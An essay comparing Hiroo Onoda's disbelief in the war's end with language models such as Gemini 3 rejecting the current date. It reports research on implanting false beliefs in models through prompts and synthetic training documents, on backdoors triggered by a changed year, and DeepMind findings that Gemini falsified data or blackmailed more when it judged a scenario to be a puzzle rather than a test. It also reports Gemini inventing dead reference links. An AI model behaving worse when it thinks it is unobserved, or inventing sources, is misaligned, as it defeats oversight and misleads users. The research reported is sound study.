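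According to probability theory, the probability a soldier gives to the war being on before any message arrives must equal the average of the probabilities he expects to have afterwards, weighted by how likely he thinks each outcome is. If a clumsy leaflet would make him surer that the war is on, then either a good leaflet or no leaflet at all must make him less sure. A soldier who distrusts every message can reasonably ignore them all, but he cannot reasonably treat every possible outcome as evidence for war. Yet Onoda read both the mistakes of 1945 and the accurate details of 1954 as signs of forgery, and almost thirteen years without a search did not persuade him of peace either.

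In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst argues that people can be rational even when their beliefs move in a predictable direction, but the argument requires rejecting standard Bayesian assumptions. Under those assumptions, Onoda's distrust cannot fully explain his disbelief. He may have been protecting himself, but he might also have forgotten in 1954 how he had reasoned nine years earlier. A diary in which he recorded his doubts and expectations before each search would be much better evidence than a memoir.

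Begby accepts that we may be unable to tell whether a particular person keeps a belief because of the evidence or social pressure, and that both may contribute. Onoda's case is especially hard to judge because his raids gave him both apparent evidence that the war was still on and a motive for believing it.

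## Language models that disbelieve the present date

Onoda may have rejected the news because he distrusted it, because he could not bear to believe it, or both. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, does not have his personal reasons for disbelief, such as having killed farmers or having to face comrades. Yet in November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 would not accept that it was 2025, and called genuine news reports fakes. Researchers say that a model believes something when it behaves as if it does, which leaves open whether it experiences anything.

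### Why the end of the data looks like the present

A language model learns from a large collection of text that ends at a training cutoff, the date after which the data contain little or nothing. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers rarely update a finished model because retraining a large one is impractical and new material can damage what it has already learned. People therefore use every model after its cutoff. Gemini 3's data reportedly ended in 2024, more than ten months before Google released it on 18 November 2025.

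A model's outdated knowledge can do harm without anybody noticing. Pęzik and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3.1 whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed help. The model relied on older, less strict American limits, and its answer did not reflect the limit of 15 that the European Union had set in February 2024.

Models are also unreliable about where their own knowledge stops. Pęzik and colleagues asked each model 1,713 questions about news events and looked for the date at which its answers suddenly got worse. For xAI's Grok 4, that was late 2024, but its stated cutoff was November 2023. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, two years before its measured limit. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had two limits. Its answers got worse for events after February 2023, and it declined to answer 95 per cent of questions about events after December 2024.

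A model can work with two different present years at once. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and checked whether the most likely next word was in the past, present or future tense. The first year for which that word is no longer in the past tense is the present year implied by the model's grammar. In 13 models tested before any chat training, this year differed from the training cutoff by about ten months on average.

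The likely reason is that, by the training cutoff, writers have described 1960 in the past tense many times but have hardly ever described the year after the cutoff that way. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted years and tenses in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, and found much the same pattern as in the model's predictions.

The year a model gives when asked comes from later training, in which developers teach it to follow instructions. Van Adrichem and colleagues added 200 to every year in that later data, and the model gave the year as 2223. They also put the date in the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. A small OLMo 2 model trained to read such a line gave the right year for 94.6 per cent of 351 target years, but its verb tenses fitted the right year for only 1.7 per cent. The best of the other models they tried, Qwen3.5-27B, gave every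 year correctly and got the tenses right for 53 per cent.

This is a narrow test, and a model that writes "there will be" about last year may never dispute the date. But the test shows that a model can repeat the current date correctly while other parts of its behaviour still depend on an earlier date.

### Gemini 3 with its search turned off

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, had access to Gemini 3 the day before its release. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* reports that when he mentioned that the date was 17 November 2025, the model treated this as a trick. He gave it news articles, images and Google search results, but it dismissed them as AI-generated fakes and listed the "dead giveaways" in the images.

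Karpathy then realised that he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. Once it could search, it confirmed the headlines he had shown it, including one about a delay to the video game *Grand Theft Auto VI*. It wrote, "My internal clock was wrong," apologised for gaslighting him, and said it was suffering from "temporal shock". This is probably a good imitation of how surprised people write, and it isn't evidence that the model was surprised.

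Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* gives a shorter version, but both reports are based on Karpathy's posts about a single conversation. He suspected his early copy of the model still had an outdated system prompt. If that prompt contained an old date, the model had conflicting dates from its developer and a stranger, and it was not so foolish to favor the developer's.

The search tool convinced the model when the search results Karpathy pasted in had not, even though the two must have contained much the same news. Karpathy had supplied all the articles and pictures himself, so a model that suspected him had little reason to treat them as separate pieces of evidence. With the tool, the model wrote its own queries and Google answered them. Onoda also began to change his mind when he could choose the evidence himself, by letting Suzuki photograph him and naming the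 officer he wanted to hear from.

However, search results are easier to fake than a visit in person from Major Taniguchi. They reach the model as text, and whoever runs the system can put anything into that text. Searching rules out a forgery by the user, but not one by the company or a tester working for it.

### Strange reasoning and sensible answers

An earlier version of Gemini had done the same. In April 2025 a user posted *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* on Google's developer forum, after noticing that the model's working notes attributed dates in 2025 to "a system clock issue" on the user's machine. When the user asked about it, the model apologised for its complete error but still described 3 April 2025 as only about a year away.

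Many models write out such notes before they answer, and users can often read them or a summary of them. In November 2025 a writer of a newsletter about AI asked Gemini 3 to edit some recent non-fiction. The system prompt gave the correct date. In its notes the model treated the date as part of a fictional scenario and doubted that GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that summer, was real. It then returned ordinary edits without mentioning any of this.

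Another user found the same behavior in Gemini 3 Pro in February 2026, this time with search on. When asked who led the US Department of War, the model gave the right name, but in its notes it had described the news reports as satire or an alternate reality. For other questions, it treated the search results as simulated and part of a test, and took the correct date in its prompt as further evidence of this. The user reported that it nearly always reached a reasonable answer after a good deal of wasted effort.

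These are a few striking examples that users picked out, so they cannot show how often the model reasoned this way. The notes also may not reflect what produced an answer. Still, the examples slightly weaken the lesson of Karpathy's story, because here the model doubted information from its trusted channel.

A much larger test in the same month suggests that the doubts did little damage to the answers. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, put 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC news to six chatbots between 9 and 22 February. The questions included the date. Gemini 3 Pro got 93.7 per cent right, and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 95.6 per cent. The chatbots that the researchers retested without search got only 51 to 61 per cent, where guessing would have given 20. Scores are lower when people ask for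 facts rather than multiple-choice letters.

Chatbots still make serious mistakes about recent events when they do not look them up. On 3 January 2026 the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, suggested that such claims came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. According to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the mistake.

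CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT answered the same question correctly two days later, after searching the web. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained it in the meantime. Searching costs money and takes time, so these companies use automatic systems to decide which questions need it, and those systems evidently failed in January. Perplexity's spokesman said its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". If so, the company's filter misclassified true news, and the model never received the evidence that would have corrected it.

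Gemini 3 still had trouble in February, and the forum post *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* describes a later case in Google's coding tool. While the user was converting a website, the model offered to add references for some remarks about a war. It made up the links, so none of them worked, and it explained that it had assumed 2026 was in the future. The ordinary Gemini chatbot gave the same user several current links. None of these reports or tests covers Gemini 4, GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2, so they don't show whether the companies' newest models still do this.

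### Facts in the prompt and facts in the training

Karpathy was telling the truth, but researchers who test how readily models accept what they are told mostly use falsehoods, because a model that repeats a true fact may have known it already.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried three ways to make Llama 3.3 believe 24 false claims, some of which contradicted basic science while others described invented events after the training cutoff. First, they had another model write twenty persuasive system prompts for each claim and used whichever worked best. Second, they trained Llama further on 40,000 invented documents that took the claim for granted, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. The third method, editing the model's internal connections, mostly failed.

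Llama used claims from both the prompts and the training documents when it wrote code or made rough estimates. But when a second model argued against a claim for four turns, Llama often gave up claims from prompts and mostly defended those from training, sometimes trying to persuade the other model. The only claims from training that it gave up easily were the most absurd ones.

An outdated model's old picture of the world comes from training and the correction comes from a prompt, so under pressure the model is more likely to drop the correction.

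Slocum and colleagues made false claims about events after the cutoff by picking surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and claiming that they had not happened. Before any extra training, Llama declined to answer about half the questions on these events. When it did answer, it often chose the false claim because that claim was more plausible. A forecaster who always predicts that no government will fall this month will usually be right, but will be wrong about the events people most want to ask about.

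Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, wanted a model that would believe anything they put in a marked place in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on invented documents about thousands of false facts, with each document placed after the fact it assumed. They then tested the model on facts it had never seen, counting an answer as belief only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned having read it in the prompt. On simple questions, the rate of belief was 9 per cent before training, 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000.

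The original model was less stubborn than the 9 per cent suggests. When it accepted a supplied fact, it nearly always said where the fact had come from, and Sutradhar and Roger scored that as a failure because they wanted the model to treat the fact as its own knowledge. Even after training, events after the cutoff were the hardest case, because the model knew nothing about them and kept crediting them to the prompt. This was a defect for their purpose, but a careful person would also give the source of news he could not check.

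A model often has no good way to judge such news by its content. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected 40 true claims about events after October 2023, the knowledge cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and had another model write 240 false ones. GPT-4o-mini reported that it had no reliable factual basis for judging 108 of the false claims, or 45 per cent. When it played various American adults and rated every claim's believability from 1 to 7, it scored the true claims only 0.28 points higher on average than those 108 false ones.

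That figure of 108 depends on the model's account of what it knows, and such accounts are not very reliable. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on share prices, inflation figures and other dated American facts. GPT-5 got 76 per cent of them right, after adjustments for easy guesses, but reported knowing only 38 per cent. Even on the facts it said it did not know, it was right 61 per cent of the time, compared with about 27 per cent expected by chance.

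Qian and colleagues then told GPT-5 to assume a past date and predict what came next. Statements that the outcome was already known fell from 39 per cent to 1 per cent, but accuracy hardly changed because the model was still using information from after that date.

### Onoda and Gemini

Gemini 3 looked for signs of forgery in genuine pictures, as Onoda did in a genuine surrender order. Both found some, because almost any real document contains something that looks odd to a suspicious reader. Onoda's training at the Nakano School had taught him to expect enemy propaganda. Gemini's suspicion probably also came from its training, though nobody needed to intend it. In a collection of text that ends in 2024, anything set in November 2025 has to be a forecast, a story or a mistake.

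Developers also test and train models on invented scenarios, many of them set in the future. Suppose that nine out of ten future-dated prompts in a model's training are made up. The model would start with odds of 1 to 9 that such a prompt is real. For prompts from ordinary users, the right odds might be 99 to 1. The model would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 891 to move from its starting odds to the right ones.

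The model's suspicion has some basis. Researchers do plant false facts in models, sometimes to convince them that they are not in a test. The Americans also dropped leaflets on Lubang during the war, but they had no reason to keep faking peace for decades afterward. People, by contrast, will probably keep inventing scenarios for language models for as long as they build them.

In a close parallel to Onoda's propaganda training, Guo and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, a list of the persuasion tricks that false claims tend to use. The model then became worse at telling true claims from false ones about events it had no information on, because it trusted the true claims less and the false ones about as much as before. When they added a reminder that a persuasive claim is not necessarily false, it did much better than it had without the list. A similar reminder, that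 a message with misprints is not necessarily fake, would have been useful to Onoda. GPT-4o-mini improved even without the reminder, so the list does not harm every model.

In April 2025, Gemini 2.5 apologized for having the date wrong, then immediately counted from the old date. Yokoi made a similar mistake when he came home accepting that the war was over but still assuming that the army existed. Both had accepted a large change without working through all its consequences. Yokoi corrected himself over the following weeks as he saw how Japan had changed. But Van Adrichem and colleagues found that restating the year, however many times, did not move the small OLMo model's tenses out of the range from 2019 to 2030.

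A holdout's false beliefs also change what he thinks he may do. Onoda shot farmers he took for enemies because he believed the war was still going on. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind looked for a similar effect in Gemini, using scenarios in which a model could achieve its goal by cheating, falsifying records or blackmailing an executive. Another model read Gemini's working notes and judged what Gemini believed about its situation. Gemini behaved better than usual when it suspected a trap or a safety test, and worse when it decided that it was in a puzzle or a harmless simulation. In one case it suspected an ethics test, falsified the data anyway, and called the task "an incredibly clever puzzle".

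Google DeepMind says that this is only a correlation. Gemini may behave badly because it thinks nothing is real, or the scenarios that look most like puzzles may also be the ones that most invite cheating. Unlike Onoda, Gemini harmed nobody, because the scenarios were invented. Google DeepMind did not test what happens when a model mistakes real events for fiction. The dead links in Google's coding tool are a small example of what might happen, since invented references would be harmless if the year were imaginary. But the only evidence that the model invented them for this reason is what it said afterwards.

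An important difference from the human cases is that Gemini had no companion like Kozuka to agree with it, no family to disgrace, no killings to answer for, and no risk of being tried for accepting that it was 2025. It also gave up its view soon after it could search. Its arguments against Karpathy's evidence were still much like Onoda's against the leaflets. This fits the view that a firm prior and a suspicion of deception are enough to produce such arguments without any motive, but it does not prove that they were enough for Onoda. Gemini learned to argue from people's writing, quite possibly including many stories about people who see through a trick.

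A model usually keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so it cannot build up decades of rejected evidence or come to depend on having been right, but it also cannot stay persuaded. Gemini 3 accepted the date from Karpathy's search tool in November, and in February other copies of it were still calling the news satire. When Minagawa learned on Guam that the war was over, he could go and tell Itō, but copies of a model do not talk to each other in this way. They will all tend to make the same mistake until the model's developers retrain it or change its instructions.

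### Believing too readily

Training models to accept what users and websites tell them about the present would have avoided the dispute with Karpathy, but it would also make them easy to fool. Suzgun and colleagues took questions about real news and added a false detail, of the kind a person might misremember from a report. Chatbots that had scored 88 to 96 per cent on the original questions scored between 19 and 70 per cent on the altered ones. The most easily fooled chatbot accepted the false detail and based its answer on it 64 per cent of the time.

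In February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began asking Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT about claims shortly before publishing its own checks. Various models misidentified AI-generated political banners and a forged council poster as genuine, and wrongly identified pictures as coming from Iran or Israel. Some of these errors concerned a war that was still going on, about which the models' training data could have contained little.

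An attacker may also be able to trigger hidden behaviour in a model by changing the year it treats as current, as van Adrichem and colleagues note. Developers make this easier when they build models to accept any date in a prompt.

Suppose that 90 per cent of the startling news a model hears is true. Rejecting a true report costs its user 1, and accepting a false one costs 10. A model that believes everything then costs 1 per report on average, and one that believes nothing costs 0.9, so there is little to choose between them. Now suppose that it searches first and ends up wrong one time in ten, whether the report is true or false. Its average cost is

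$$0.1\times 0.1\times 10+0.9\times 0.1\times 1=0.19$$

plus the price of the search. It does better than either of the others as long as a search costs less than about 0.7.

Onoda would have risked being shot if he had checked who was calling him. A chatbot can search in seconds, so it or its developers have much less excuse for guessing. But the search has to find the right pages. Suzgun and colleagues traced over 70 per cent of the chatbots' errors to missing or wrong sources, and found that chatbots that had the right source usually answered correctly.

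When search is off, the best option seems to be for a model to name its source, as the untrained Qwen model tends to do. Without deciding whether Karpathy was lying, Gemini could have told him that its own data ended in 2024, that his articles gave a later date, and that it would rely on them for the rest of the conversation.
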